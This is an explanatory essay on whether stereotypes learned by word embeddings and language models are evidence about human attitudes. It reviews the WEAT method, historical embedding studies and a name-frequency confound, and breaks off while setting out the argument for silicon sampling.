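# Whether biases learned from web text are evidence about human populations

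## The question and the chain from people to model answers

Large language models are programs that learn to generate text from enormous collections of human writing, much of it from the web. Along with grammar and facts, they absorb social stereotypes, political leanings and some human errors in reasoning. Researchers disagree about what these learned biases tell us. Some read them as a record of what people think, while others see them as harms to remove or as quirks of the models that match no population. If the biases do record attitudes, social scientists have a cheap new source of data about people, but otherwise studies that use models this way describe only the models.

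The disagreement predates chatbots. In *Man is to Computer Programmer as Woman is to Homemaker?*, Bolukbasi, Chang and colleagues (2016) tested a simpler kind of language program, which completed "man is to computer programmer as woman is to" with "homemaker". The program had learned from Google News articles, many written by professional journalists. Bolukbasi and colleagues concluded that the association would do harm in use, so engineers should remove it. They imagined a search engine ranking two student web pages, identical except for the names John and Mary, and putting John's first when someone looks for a computer scientist. They then developed a way to remove gender from words such as "nurse" while keeping it in words such as "mother", whose definitions include it.

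Caliskan-Islam, Bryson and Narayanan (2016), in *Semantics derived automatically from language corpora necessarily contain human biases*, found the same kind of association in a program trained on general web text and in another trained on Google News. Narayanan, a computer scientist at Princeton, drew nearly the opposite lesson from this. In a blog post about the work for Princeton CITP, *Language necessarily contains human biases, and so will machines trained on language corpora*, he argued that such associations are part of what words mean, and that deleting them "necessarily harms meaning". He would leave the learned associations alone and control how a system acts on them. On that reading, the stereotype is a fact about the language, and perhaps about the people who use it.

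### How a model learns from text

Both studies used word embeddings, which represent each word as a list of numbers, 300 in these cases. An algorithm sets the numbers so that words with similar surroundings get similar lists. Differences between lists also carry information. For example, subtracting the list for "woman" from the list for "man" gives a result close to "king" minus "queen". A program completes an analogy by doing this arithmetic and finding the word whose list is nearest to the result.

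Modern language models perform a more general task, estimating how probable each possible next token (a word or piece of a word) is after any stretch of text. In symbols, the model is a probability distribution p(xₙ | x₁, …, xₙ₋₁). *Out of One, Many* (Argyle, Busby and colleagues, 2022) gives the example that "home" is likely after "Can you come" and "bananas" is not, while the reverse is true after "Can you eat". To write, the model draws a token at random according to its estimated probabilities, adds it to the text and repeats. One prompt can therefore yield different answers, so a researcher learns more from how often each answer comes up than from any single completion.

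The probabilities come first from pretraining, the largest stage of training. A training program runs through a very large body of text, the corpus. At each point it compares the model's estimate with the token that actually came next and adjusts the model's billions of internal numbers to make that token a little more likely. Resnik (2024), in *Large Language Models Are Biased Because They Are Large Language Models*, stresses that pretraining measures success by how closely the model matches the distribution of human-written text. That standard doesn't measure whether a sentence is true or fair, or how many people would agree with it.

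Pretraining produces a base model, which continues text but follows instructions poorly. In post-training, developers then give the model examples of instructions with good responses, adjust it toward answers that evaluators prefer, and train it to refuse some requests. *Balancing Large Language Model Alignment and Algorithmic Fidelity in Social Science Research* (Lyman, Hepner and colleagues, 2025) describes pretraining as an attempt to match the data and post-training as a conscious effort to change behaviour.

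The Allen Institute for AI publishes the data and the model from every training stage of its OLMo 3 family, which gives a sense of the stages' relative sizes. *Olmo 3* (Ettinger, Bertsch and colleagues, 2025) reports up to 5.9 trillion tokens of pretraining, then 100 billion tokens chosen to strengthen mathematics, code and general knowledge, then 50 or 100 billion more to extend the model to long documents. The second stage deliberately includes some instructions and worked reasoning, so even this base model has learned from more than text that people happened to leave on the web.

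### Social, cognitive and statistical bias

A social bias is a systematic association of a social group with a trait, role or value. In *Analyzing Occupational Gender Bias across the LLM Training Lifecycle*, Gadhia, Hoyle and Stańczak (2026) had OLMo 3 write short life stories of workers from prompts that did not state the worker's gender. The base model continued the opening "The [occupation] is". Across the versions they tested, the odds that a secretary was a woman were about eight times the odds for an artist, while the odds for a carpenter were less than a hundredth of those for an artist.

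A cognitive bias is a systematic departure from a standard of sound reasoning, and it need not involve social groups. In the framing effect, people judge an operation more favourably when told that 90 percent of patients survive it than when told that 10 percent die, although the facts are the same. A model that recommends the operation under one description and advises against it under the other shows the same bias.

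Statistical bias is the gap between what an estimate gives on average and the true value. *Generating the Modal Worker* (van der Linden, Kumar and colleagues, 2025) compared more than 1.5 million profiles of imaginary American workers from four models with figures from the US Bureau of Labor Statistics. The profiles underrepresented White workers by 31 percentage points and overrepresented Hispanic workers by 17. Labelling may explain some of this difference, since the official figures can count one worker in two categories and the models seldom gave anyone two. Even so, such profiles are not a sound way to estimate the make-up of an occupation.

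A model can have a strong social bias and still be statistically accurate about an unequal population. Caliskan-Islam and colleagues took 50 occupation words and measured how much closer each was to words like "she" and "sister" than to words like "he" and "brother". Each of these associations is a social bias by the definition above. Their correlation with the actual percentage of women in each occupation in the United States in 2015 was 0.90, where 1 would be a perfect straight-line match.

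Accuracy does not settle whether anyone should act on the association. Resnik points out that nurses are likely to wear a dress to a formal occasion, but that it would still be wrong to assume at a party that a woman in a dress is more likely to be a nurse than a man in a suit. A high correlation also does not rule out statistical bias, because estimates can rank all the occupations correctly and still be too high for nearly all of them. OLMo 3 comes close to this pattern. Gadhia and colleagues found that its stories featured women more often than the labour figures would suggest in all but the most male-dominated jobs, though secretaries were still more often women than carpenters were.

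### From a population to an answer

A chain of steps connects a population to a model's answer. Some people in the population write, and they choose what to say. A developer collects and filters their text and trains a model on it, and the model then answers a particular prompt. An inference from that answer back to the population can fail at any of these steps.

People who write on the web are an unrepresentative sample. Argyle and colleagues say that internet users do not represent most populations of interest, and that a corpus captures them at a fixed moment. Caliskan-Islam and colleagues acknowledge the same about their web text, which they suspect is disproportionately American.

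Writers also leave out what everyone takes for granted. This reporting bias can reverse the result of a simple count. Bolukbasi and colleagues note that "male nurse" is several times more frequent than "female nurse", so a program that only counted pairs of words would associate nurses with men. Their embedding still placed "nurse" nearer to "female", because it drew on the whole range of words that appear near "nurse". A method that uses more of the text can therefore sometimes correct for reporting bias.

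Developers clean and reweight web text before training on it. Ettinger and colleagues started with 9 trillion cleaned tokens, removed duplicates, added many academic papers, and repeated text that scored well for quality, which left a mix of about 6 trillion tokens. An opinion's share of that mix may differ from its share of the web, and even more from its share of the public. Training can then exaggerate or flatten a pattern in the mix, and post-training changes it again. In OLMo 3, post-training roughly tripled the odds that the model treated a worker of unspecified gender as a woman.

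The last link is the prompt, and the "homemaker" case has a flaw here. In *Fair is Better than Sensational*, Nissim, van Noord and van der Goot (2019) found that the code behind such analogies prevents the program from returning any word from the question, so it could not answer "Man is to computer programmer as woman is to computer programmer." Without this restriction, the program gave exactly that answer. They do not doubt that embeddings encode human biases, but they think analogies are a bad way to show it.

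A newer experiment shows a different weakness at the same link. Chen, West and Gonen (2026), in *Guilt by Association*, gave nine language models sentences such as "Someone shopped at a cosmetics store" and asked for the person's likely gender. The answers shifted toward "female", both when the person had shopped at the store and when they had only walked past it. For items stereotyped as feminine, mere presence raised the share of "female" answers from 14.2 to 34.8 percent. Across all items, its effect was 73 percent as large as that of engaging with the item. Presumably few people believe that women are especially likely to walk past shops. The association between cosmetics and women may well come from human writing, but a researcher would be wrong to read the completion as a judgement about the passer-by.

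### When a bias counts as evidence

A model's biases can still be useful evidence, even if they are imperfect evidence. A bias is evidence that a population holds an attitude if the bias is more likely when the population holds that attitude than when it does not. The further apart those two probabilities are, the stronger the evidence.

Take a researcher who is evenly divided, at 50 percent, on whether a population holds some attitude. Suppose that a model would show the matching bias with probability 0.8 if the population held the attitude, and with probability 0.1 if it did not. The model shows the bias. By Bayes' rule, the probability that the population holds the attitude becomes

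(0.5 × 0.8) / (0.5 × 0.8 + 0.5 × 0.1) ≈ 0.89.

If the 0.1 becomes 0.6 and nothing else changes, the same observation raises the probability only to 57 percent. This second model is just as good at picking up the attitude where it exists, but its bias is weak evidence because it would probably have appeared even if the population did not hold the attitude.

Much of the argument over learned biases is about that second number. The analogy code is an extreme case. It could not return "computer programmer", so it was certain to return some other word whatever the journalists who wrote the news articles thought. The fact that it returned a different word is therefore no evidence of their views. Only the fact that the word was "homemaker" rather than, say, "engineer" could be evidence.

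Agreement between models should be interpreted with the same care. Van der Linden and colleagues found that all four models they tested, from companies in the United States, China and France, exaggerated the gender make-up of occupations similarly, and they suspect shared structural causes. Under the first set of probabilities above, one biased model gives odds of 8 to 1 that the population holds the attitude. Four biased models would give odds of 4,096 to 1 if they were independent, but the odds would stay near 8 to 1 if all four inherited the bias from one source.

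The absence of a bias can also be evidence. In the first example, finding no bias in the model would lower the probability from 50 to about 18 percent. But if a developer has trained the bias out regardless of what the public thinks, its absence is not evidence about the public.

### What the evidence might be about

A researcher studying "attitudes" may mean any of four things: what people privately believe, what they tell a survey, what they do, or what their culture's writing says. These differ from one another even when no model is involved. Psychologists often try to measure private attitudes with the Implicit Association Test, which times how quickly people pair, for instance, female names with words about careers. Bolukbasi and colleagues observe that the results often disagree with what the same people report about themselves. Caliskan-Islam and colleagues cite a laboratory study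 in which scores on the test did not predict how cooperatively people behaved.

The same bias can therefore be good evidence for one target and poor evidence for another. The 0.90 correlation with women's share of occupations concerns the jobs people hold. Someone can know that most nurses are women without having an opinion on who ought to be a nurse.

Caliskan-Islam and colleagues also revisited a field experiment in which employers received nearly 5,000 résumés that differed only in the applicant's name. Applicants with European American names were 50 percent more likely to get an interview offer than those with African American names. In the embedding, European American names were also closer to pleasant words like "joy" and "friend". That fits the employers' behaviour, but the link between pleasant associations and interview offers is an assumption, as the researchers acknowledge.

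Some researchers measure the targets separately. *More Women, Same Stereotypes* (2025) matches 106 occupations to labour statistics, which describe the workforce, and to people's ratings of how masculine each job seems, which describe the stereotype. *Gender Gaps Correlate with Gender Bias in Social Media Word Embeddings* builds embeddings from 2018 Twitter posts in 143 countries and compares their gender bias with survey responses and, separately, with measured gaps in education, politics, economics and health. Claims about a culture's writing are the easiest to support, since they do not depend on who did not write or what writers left out, but they are also the least informative about the population at large.

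The main views differ over how much of the chain a researcher can trust. Caliskan, Bryson and Narayanan (2017), in *Semantics derived automatically from language corpora contain human-like biases*, hold that text contains "recoverable and accurate imprints of our historic biases". Argyle and colleagues go further, arguing that a model holds the biases of many groups at once, so a researcher can give it descriptions of people and obtain a silicon sample, a set of survey answers that stands in for theirs. Resnik argues that the harmful biases follow from the basic design of language models and are a reason to reconsider that design. His view need not contradict the other two, since, as Lyman and colleagues remark, a social scientist may want a model to reproduce the same prejudice that makes a chatbot harmful. Others challenge these views more directly because they think that much of what models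 get wrong is machine bias, error that follows no human group and varies by topic and model. On the most cautious view, researchers should accept model answers as information about people only after calibrating them, that is, correcting them with a sample of answers from real people.

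## The view that learned associations record a culture's attitudes

Caliskan and colleagues start from what linguists call the distributional hypothesis, which holds that the contexts in which people use a word capture much of what it means. Bryson (2016), one of the three researchers, went further in a blog post about the work, writing that meaning is "no more or less than how a word is used". On this theory, pleasantness is part of the meaning of "flower" because people write about flowers alongside gifts and weddings. Likewise, if people keep writing about a group alongside crime and poverty, those associations become part of the meaning of the group's name.

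The algorithm that builds an embedding learns only from text. So if "rose" ends up close to "pleasure", the closeness must come from the text, which people wrote. A researcher can therefore look for a culture's associations in its writing, including ones that few people would admit to in an interview.

Caliskan and colleagues suggested several uses for their method. A psychologist who suspects that people hold some unspoken association could test for it in a corpus before recruiting participants. Researchers with enough text by two demographic groups could compare the groups' associations, and historians could study populations they can no longer interview. Caliskan and colleagues also raised the possibility that language reflects every implicit bias people have. If so, people might pick up prejudices just by learning a language, and anyone who proposes a more elaborate explanation of prejudice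 should first show that this one is not enough.

The argument has two weak points. The algorithm might add associations that are not in the text, and the text might contain associations that its writers do not hold.

### The Implicit Association Test

To show that an embedding contains human associations, Caliskan and colleagues compared it with associations measured mainly by the Implicit Association Test (IAT), which Greenwald, McGhee and Schwartz introduced in 1998. In the test, a person sorts words as quickly as possible using two keys. In one round, flowers share a key with pleasant words and insects share the other with unpleasant words. Another round reverses the pairings. Most people are faster when flowers go with pleasant words, and psychologists take the difference in speed as a sign that the two ideas are linked in the person's mind.

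Researchers usually report the result as an effect size, d, which is the difference between the average log-transformed response times, divided by their standard deviation. By convention, 0.2 is small, 0.5 medium and 0.8 large. The flower test, with 32 participants, had an effect size of 1.35. In a version with 26 participants, people found it easier to pair pleasant words with European American names than with African American names, with an effect size of 1.17. In an online version with 38,797 usable participants, people linked male names with careers and female names with family, with an effect size of 0.72.

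Because people taking the test never state an opinion, it can detect associations they would not report. But it does not show why a pairing is easy. A person may be quick to pair women with family because they believe the two belong together, or only because they have come across the pairing thousands of times. In the second case, the test partly measures exposure to language, and finding the same pattern in text would be less surprising.

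### The Word Embedding Association Test

The Word Embedding Association Test, or WEAT, replaces response time with closeness between words. Call a word's list of numbers its vector. The closeness of two vectors is their cosine similarity:

cos(u, v) = (u₁v₁ + u₂v₂ + … + uₙvₙ) / (|u| × |v|)

Here |u| is the length of the vector u. The result depends only on the angle between the vectors. It is 1 if they point in the same direction, 0 if they are at right angles and −1 if they point in opposite directions.

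The test needs four sets of words. X and Y are the targets, such as flowers and insects, and A and B are the attributes, such as pleasant and unpleasant words. Each target word w gets a score, its average similarity to the words in A minus its average similarity to those in B:

s(w, A, B) = mean of cos(w, a) over A − mean of cos(w, b) over B

A positive score means that the word is closer to the pleasant words. The effect size then compares the two sets of targets:

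d = (mean score in X − mean score in Y) / standard deviation of all the scores

Suppose an embedding gives each word two numbers, with one pleasant word at (1, 0) and one unpleasant word at (0, 1). The targets are two flower names and two insect names. All the vectors have length 1, so each target's similarity to the pleasant word is its first number and its similarity to the unpleasant word is its second.

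| Target | Vector | Similarity to A | Similarity to B | Score s |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Flower 1 | (0.96, 0.28) | 0.96 | 0.28 | 0.68 |
| Flower 2 | (0.8, 0.6) | 0.8 | 0.6 | 0.2 |
| Insect 1 | (0.6, 0.8) | 0.6 | 0.8 | −0.2 |
| Insect 2 | (0.28, 0.96) | 0.28 | 0.96 | −0.68 |

The flowers average 0.44 and the insects −0.44, a difference of 0.88. The four scores average zero, so their sample standard deviation is the square root of (0.68² + 0.2² + 0.2² + 0.68²) / 3, or about 0.579. Dividing 0.88 by 0.579 gives d ≈ 1.52. Dividing by 4 instead of 3 in the standard deviation gives d ≈ 1.76. With that version, the highest possible d is 2, which is the maximum that Caliskan-Islam and colleagues give.

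The researchers test whether such a result could be luck by shuffling the target words between X and Y and counting how often a random split separates the sets at least as well. There are six ways to split four words evenly between X and Y, and in this example only the original split separates them this well. The probability of getting the result by chance is therefore 1 in 6, so it is hardly any evidence. With eight words on each side there are 12,870 splits, so a clean separation is very unlikely by chance.

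The p-value and effect size mean different things in the WEAT than in the IAT, because the WEAT samples words rather than people. A very small p-value shows that the pattern is unlikely to depend on how the words were divided into the two sets, but not whether another sample of writers would produce it. Caliskan-Islam and colleagues liken the effect size to an average over everyone who contributed to the corpus, which can't show how much the contributors differ.

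A large d can also come from weak associations. If every score in the table were a tenth as large, the difference and the standard deviation would both shrink tenfold, and d would still be 1.52. This is because d measures how cleanly the two sets separate, regardless of how strong the associations are. *Directionality and representativeness are differentiable components of stereotypes in large language models* (Nicolas and Caliskan, 2024) addresses a related gap. Audits of models usually check a stereotype's direction, such as whether a trait goes more with men or with women, and ignore its representativeness, which is how prominent the trait is among the things associated with the group. Text may associate "family" more with women than with men even if family is not prominent among the things it associates with women.

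### The original results

Caliskan and colleagues looked for IATs on the attitudes of society at large that used words instead of pictures. They found eight and reused the original word lists where they could. The table shows the effect sizes in people, in an embedding trained on 840 billion tokens of web text, and in another trained on about 100 billion tokens of Google News.

| Association | People | Web text | Google News |
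|---|---|---|---|
| Flowers pleasant, insects unpleasant | 1.35 | 1.50 | 1.54 |
| Instruments pleasant, weapons unpleasant | 1.66 | 1.53 | 1.63 |
| European American names pleasant, African American names unpleasant | 1.17 | 1.41 | 0.58 |
| Male names with career, female names with family | 0.72 | 1.81 | 1.89 |
| Maths male, arts female | 0.82 | 1.06 | 0.97 |
| Science male, arts female | 1.47 | 1.24 | 1.24 |
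| Mental disease temporary, physical disease permanent | 1.01 | 1.38 | 1.30 |
| Young people's names pleasant, old people's names unpleasant | 1.42 | 1.21 | −0.08 |

All eight associations have the same direction in web text as in people. The age association does not appear in the Google News corpus, which the researchers attribute to the short list of names and how rarely those names occur in this smaller corpus.

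Effect sizes in people and in text match less well than the directions of the effects. The career and family test gives the weakest effect in people and the strongest in both corpora. Caliskan and colleagues warn against comparing the two kinds of effect size directly. Without that comparison, the tests can show which way an association runs, but not whether a culture holds one attitude more strongly than another.

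The team also designed a test to check embeddings against facts. It scores single words and compares the scores with a known quantity. This test produced the 0.90 correlation with women's share of the workers in each US occupation. The embedding had no vectors for phrases, so the researchers shortened job titles where they could ("chemical engineer" became "engineer") and dropped the rest. They then tried 50 first names that both men and women use, such as Kelly and Jordan. The scores had a correlation of 0.84 with the share of people with each name who were women in the 1990 census.

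The names are a useful control because few people have strong feelings about whether someone named Kelly should be a woman. The embedding presumably learned what proportion of people named Kelly are women from ordinary references to them, and it may have learned the proportions for nurses and carpenters in the same way.

### A century of books

In *Word embeddings quantify 100 years of gender and ethnic stereotypes* (2018), Garg, Schiebinger and colleagues took up the idea of studying people who can no longer be interviewed. One of the team, James Zou, had earlier worked with Bolukbasi on removing gender stereotypes from embeddings. The team told Stanford News (2018) that researchers could instead use the stereotypes as "a historical lens".

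Garg and colleagues used nine embeddings, one for each decade from the 1910s to the 1990s, that other researchers had trained on Google Books and the Corpus of Historical American English. The second source has only about 410 million tokens, but according to *Mechanisms upholding the persistence of stigma across 100 years of historical text*, it keeps an equal balance of fiction and non-fiction throughout. Without that balance, a shift from novels to manuals could look like a shift in attitudes. To score an occupation, Garg and colleagues averaged the vectors of words for women and, separately, those of words for men, then measured how much closer the occupation's vector was to one average than to the other.

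They first checked the gender associations of occupation words in a present-day embedding, trained on Google News, against women's share of each occupation in 2015. The r² was 0.499, so one measure accounts for about half of the variation in the other. This is a correlation of about 0.71, well below the 0.90 that Caliskan and colleagues found. The two studies used different corpora, occupations and measures of distance, so the strength of the match depends on the researcher's choices as well as on the text.

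The historical match was weaker but fairly stable. In every decade the scores correlated with women's share of occupations, with an r² of at least 0.123. A single formula for converting scores to percentages, fitted to all decades at once, had an r² of 0.236. Adjusting the formula for each decade raised this only to 0.298, so a given score corresponded to roughly the same share of women in every decade. From the 1950s to the 1990s, the average occupation's score became less male and closer to neutral as women moved into these jobs. In each decade, though, occupations with equal numbers of men and women were closer to words for men.

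The correlations for ethnic groups were weaker. The researchers used surnames to represent the groups and found an r² of 0.279 for Hispanic workers' share of occupations in 2010 and 0.065 for Asian workers' share. They left out Black Americans, whose surnames overlap too much with those of White Americans.

Job figures are weak evidence about attitudes, so the team also used surveys from 1977 and 1990. Participants had rated how strongly each of 230 adjectives, such as "headstrong" and "fickle", was associated with men or women. The embedding scores for the 1970s and 1990s agreed with these ratings more than expected by chance, but the r² was as low as 0.095, meaning the scores did not account for most of the variation in the ratings.

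Another comparison, in the 2017 preprint of the study, tests more directly whether the embedding reflects who holds each job or stereotypes about the job. Garg and colleagues used online workers' ratings of how stereotypically male or female each occupation was. Taken separately, the ratings had an r² of 0.66 with the Google News scores, and women's actual share of each occupation had an r² of 0.41. When both were included in one statistical model, the ratings still predicted the scores, but the job shares added no detectable predictive power. Where the embedding scores differed from what the job shares would predict, the ratings tended to differ in the same direction, with a correlation of 0.65.

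This is good evidence that text contains stereotypes beyond the facts of employment. Still, the raters reported which sex people associate with a job, and someone can know a stereotype while rejecting it. The raters were also online workers, who may not represent the United States.

After these checks, Garg and colleagues examined attitudes for which they had no survey. In the 1910s the adjectives most strongly associated with Asian surnames, relative to White ones, included "barbaric", "monstrous" and "hateful". By the 1990s they included "passive", "sensitive" and "complacent". Adjectives about intelligence became more associated with women after the 1960s, while those about appearance showed no clear trend. The researchers warn that the ranking of any single word is noisy, and that what people wrote in 1910 may not reflect popular attitudes at the time.

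An association can also change because people start using a phrase differently. *Using word embeddings to investigate cultural biases* describes Rodman's study of 3,105 New York Times articles with "equality" in the headline. From 1855 to 1955, "social" became less closely associated with "equality". The shift followed the decline of "social equality" as a euphemism in writing about racial segregation. Someone who saw only the numbers might have concluded that Americans were losing interest in an equal society.

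### Class, languages and more social groups

Kozlowski, Taddy and Evans (2019), in *The Geometry of Culture*, extended the approach to the meanings of social class. They treat an idea such as wealth as a direction in the embedding. A researcher chooses pairs of opposites, such as "rich" and "poor", subtracts one vector from the other in each pair, and averages the results. The cosine between this direction and any other word's vector shows where the word lies between the two ends. Joseph and Morgan (2020), in *When do Word Embeddings Accurately Reflect Surveys on our Beliefs about People?*, report that Kozlowski and colleagues placed 59 concepts on 20 such dimensions and that using more words at each end generally improved the measurement. Agreement with surveys was much better on dimensions where people's ratings of the concepts were more spread out. Kozlowski and colleagues cautioned that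 one can learn little from such agreement about how people use these associations in social life.

Lewis and Lupyan (2020) used embeddings to compare cultural biases across societies. *Gender stereotypes embedded in natural language are stronger in more economically developed and individualistic countries* (2023) applied translated IAT word lists to 82 language versions of Wikipedia and 75 collections of web text. Associations of men with careers, maths and science, and of women with family and the arts, were stronger in the languages of richer and more individualistic countries. One might have expected the reverse if the scores simply recorded how far women are shut out of education and paid work. The comparison also treats each language as if it belonged to one country, which is awkward for English or Spanish, and assumes that a translated list is as natural in Turkish as the original is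 in English.

The historical work has since expanded well beyond gender and ethnicity. *Extracting intersectional stereotypes from embeddings* notes that researchers have traced English-language stereotypes across 200 years, but that most of this work treats each group separately. A culture's associations with Black women are not the sum of its associations with women and with Black people. *Mechanisms upholding the persistence of stigma* starts from a list of 93 stigmatized identities and conditions, and merges some of them because single-word embeddings cannot represent them separately.

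### Which beliefs embeddings recover

Most of these projects checked a few associations against existing surveys, but Joseph and Morgan collected new data. They asked 247 American online workers about 57 identities, such as "judge", "toddler" and "thug", with about 15 people rating each one. The questions covered 17 dimensions, including how good, powerful, old or female such a person typically is, what percentage are of each race, and how strongly the identity brings to mind institutions like medicine or the law. They tried to recover the average answers from 12 public embeddings, using several established ways of choosing words and measuring positions, and repeated the analysis on three older sets of survey data.

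The correlation between embedding and survey averaged 0.32 across all combinations. Joseph and Morgan took this to mean that embeddings reflect people's beliefs on average. The 0.32 figure includes some poor combinations, but it is modest, with the two measures sharing about a tenth of their variation.

The embeddings' accuracy depended more on the dimension measured than on the method of measurement. They recovered institutional associations and gender fairly well but race poorly. Most of the difference came from how much the survey answers varied from one identity to another. If respondents give nearly all identities a similar racial make-up, an embedding has little variation to match. Across dimensions, the correlation between the spread of survey answers and the accuracy of the embeddings was 0.91.

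A defender of embeddings could argue that they failed on race because of the list of identities. Joseph and Morgan agree that a list full of racialized but ungendered identities might reverse the result. The list also made the gender test easy, because it includes "mother" and "brother", which are gendered by definition. Still, embeddings did well on gender in separate data on occupations, where definitions help less.

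The researchers also looked at individual beliefs. For the typical age of a boy, for example, they took all the identities that respondents clearly thought younger or older than boys and counted how many the embedding put on the correct side. Average accuracy across all beliefs was 74.9 percent, compared with about 50 percent for guessing. Accuracy was almost perfect at the extremes. An embedding captured how strongly people associate "thug" and "criminal" with Black Americans, but not how strongly they associate "liberal" with them. "Liberal" was similar to the other two identities on the other factors the researchers considered, and they could not explain the difference.

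The 74.9 percent comes from the best-performing method for each dimension, which Joseph and Morgan could identify only because they had the survey answers. A historian studying 1910 has no survey answers with which to choose a method. Nine of the 12 embeddings were the best for at least one dimension, so none is a safe default. Joseph and Morgan suggest it may be safest to study only the most extreme results. However, these are often the beliefs that everyone already knows people hold.

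### When the score measures how rare a name is

The most damaging test of the view is *Negative Associations in Word Embeddings Predict anti-Black Bias Across Regions* (van Loon, Giorgi and colleagues, 2022). The researchers used 1.12 billion tweets from 214 American metropolitan areas to test whether areas whose tweets showed more anti-Black bias were also more prejudiced by other measures. Few areas had enough tweets to train a good embedding from scratch, so they trained a shared embedding on about a million tweets drawn from all the areas, then continued training a separate copy for each area on 500,000 of its tweets. They ran the WEAT on each copy, using the names and the pleasant and unpleasant words from Caliskan and colleagues, and averaged the results of five repetitions.

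The approach seemed to work at first. The scores were related to all five outside measures, even after controlling for poverty, education, population, density, rural households and region. The table gives the standardized coefficients, where 0 means no linear relationship.

| Measure in the same area | No controls | Standard controls | Control for name frequency |
|---|---|---|---|
| Implicit bias (IAT) | 0.23 | 0.22 | 0.06 |
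| Explicit bias | 0.23 | 0.14 | 0.10 |
| Racial resentment | −0.19 | −0.10 | −0.05 |
| Opposition to affirmative action | −0.23 | −0.18 | −0.08 |
| Residential segregation | −0.19 | −0.12 | −0.12 |

Three of the five relationships were the opposite of what this view predicts. Areas with more racial resentment, for instance, had less anti-Black bias in their tweets, as measured by the WEAT. When van Loon and colleagues controlled for how often Black names appeared relative to White names, none of the five relationships remained statistically significant.

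Their explanation is that the embedding algorithm tends to place common words near other common words and rare words near rare ones. People use positive words more often than negative ones, so a rare name ends up closer to negative words even if nobody writes anything unkind about the people who bear it. Black names are rare in tweets from areas where few Black people live, so those areas get a high bias score. The score was therefore a rough measure of how many Black people lived in an area, which is related to attitudes and segregation for other reasons.

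The evidence is clearest for implicit bias, where the coefficient falls from 0.23 to 0.06. It is weaker for segregation, where the coefficient stays at −0.12 when the control for name frequency replaces the standard controls, but narrowly misses significance. Even so, the study undermines a step in the original argument. Caliskan-Islam and colleagues reasoned that the associations were too strong and too numerous to be due to chance, and so must reflect biases in the culture. But the effect of word frequency is neither chance nor a cultural bias. Because it can appear reliably across corpora, it makes a biased score more likely even where the attitude is absent.

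The original race result may have the same problem. Caliskan and colleagues dropped 18 of the 50 African American names because they were too rare in the web text, then removed 18 European American names at random to keep the lists equal in length. The remaining names could still differ in how common they were. In another study, which van Loon and colleagues cite, Wolfe and Caliskan found that WEAT scores for names unique to ethnic minorities were closely related to how often the names occurred.

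Frequency could also have contributed to the historical trend for Asian Americans. As immigration grew, Asian surnames presumably became more common in American books, and that alone could have moved their vectors away from words like "barbaric". Garg and colleagues checked that the quality of their group vectors stayed steady over time, but that does not rule out such drift. However, the association with words for outsiders also fell in periods with little Chinese immigration, which more frequent surnames would not easily explain.

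Van Loon and colleagues recommend controlling for word frequency or using embeddings with its influence removed. But they found the problem only because they thought to look for it, and an extensive set of ordinary controls had missed it.

### Word lists and sample sizes

A WEAT score also depends on the words that define it. Mirzaev, Schulte and colleagues (2019) observe in *Considerations for the Interpretation of Bias Measures of Word Embeddings* that researchers choose these words to match their own intuitions about the bias. When Joseph and Morgan defined gender by the labels on their survey scale instead of by "he" and "she", the correlation with people's answers dropped by about 0.5 on average, although using the survey's own words might be expected to improve the match.

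*A Bayesian approach to uncertainty in word embedding bias estimation* (2023) objects that the word lists are usually short. Most of the gender tests in the original study had eight words on each side, so a single odd word could move the result noticeably. The disappearing age effect came from lists of eight names. The paper also criticizes many studies for including no neutral words for comparison. If "cooking" is closer to "she" than to "he" by 0.05, but a neutral word like "table" is too, the difference isn't specific to cooking.

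The replies to these objections are partly convincing. Caliskan and colleagues took their word lists from published psychology experiments, so they could not have picked words to get the results they wanted. The gender scores of their occupation words also correlated at 0.88 between the web and Google News embeddings. Garg and colleagues repeated their analysis with other lists and with random subsets of the words and got similar answers. Joseph and Morgan found that the choice of defining words had only a limited effect outside the one bad case for gender. The objections are therefore weaker against a broad pattern over dozens of occupations than against a single score from a few rare names. A measured bias can also depend on the corpus, and in some cases removing particular documents is enough to reduce it.

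Stability across lists addresses only some of the criticism, because a stable score can still measure the wrong thing. Van Loon and colleagues averaged five runs over hundreds of thousands of tweets per area, and their scores still correlated with name frequency.

### Which attitudes the results support

The results best support claims about a culture's writing. American books came to associate women more with a wide range of occupations over the twentieth century, and English-language web text associates women with family. Even for these claims, a researcher has to check word frequency, because a group that writers rarely mention can look like one they disparage.

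Embeddings are also fair evidence of how people will answer survey questions about widely known stereotypes. The results are strongest for gender and for identities that people rate as extreme. A researcher who has no survey to check against should expect many errors on race, less familiar identities and matters where people disagree. Most of the survey questions are about what a typical nurse or thug is like, and few are about how people feel about nurses or what they think the law should be.

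It is harder to tell whether learned associations record private attitudes. The eight matches with the IAT suggest that text and people share the same associations, and some evidence suggests that the link holds even where people report no attitude. *Implicit Bias Reflects the Company That Words Keep* examined words that people rate as neutral but that tend to appear near positive or negative words. People's implicit associations with these words matched the tone of the words around them. The neutral ratings came from different participants, so the study did not show that the same person feels neutral and reacts otherwise. The paper concludes that biased word pairings may be enough to create implicit bias, which is close to the suggestion of Caliskan and colleagues that people absorb prejudice with language. If that is right, the IAT and the embedding both reflect exposure to the same word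 pairings, and their agreement is weaker evidence of what anyone believes on reflection.

The best evidence about what people do concerns the jobs they hold, and evidence about how they treat one another is thin. *Specificity and incremental predictive validity of implicit attitudes* notes that implicit attitudes usually have only a modest relationship with individuals' behaviour towards other groups, but a considerably stronger one when researchers compare whole regions. However, name frequency distorted the WEAT's results in regional comparisons. The match with the résumé experiment, in which employers favoured applicants with European American names, has a similar weakness. Caliskan and colleagues found effects of 1.50 and 1.28 for the experiment's names, using two sets of pleasant and unpleasant words, but they again had to leave out names that were too rare and did not control for how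 common the others were.

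## The view that a conditioned model can stand in for groups of people

An embedding averages over everyone who contributed to its corpus, so a researcher comparing conservatives with liberals needs a separate corpus from each. Asking a chatbot for its opinions has much the same limitation. WODC, the research centre of the Dutch justice ministry, suggested in 2023 that ChatGPT might replace some polling about stereotypes, since its answers would represent a general consensus of the internet. When WODC's researchers asked it about nearly 400 groups, the answers were consistently positive about some, such as religious groups, and negative about others, such as politicians and police officers. This consistency shows that ChatGPT had learned stereotypes, but it doesn't show which people held them.

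Argyle and colleagues think a language model can help with the second question too. They argue that GPT-3, which OpenAI released in 2020, contains many biases, some of them opposed to each other, whereas most discussions treat a model's bias as a single property of the whole model. Researchers can select among these biases by conditioning, which means giving the model a description of a person or group before asking a question. The same model will disparage Democrats after one description and Republicans after another.

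### The argument in steps

The argument has four premises:

1. The corpus contains writing by members of many groups, whose attitudes differ.
2. A model trained to predict this writing learns the groups' separate patterns as well as the overall average.
3. A description of a person leads the model to answer according to the pattern of people who fit the description.
4. That pattern matches the attitudes of the real group, including members who wrote nothing in the corpus.

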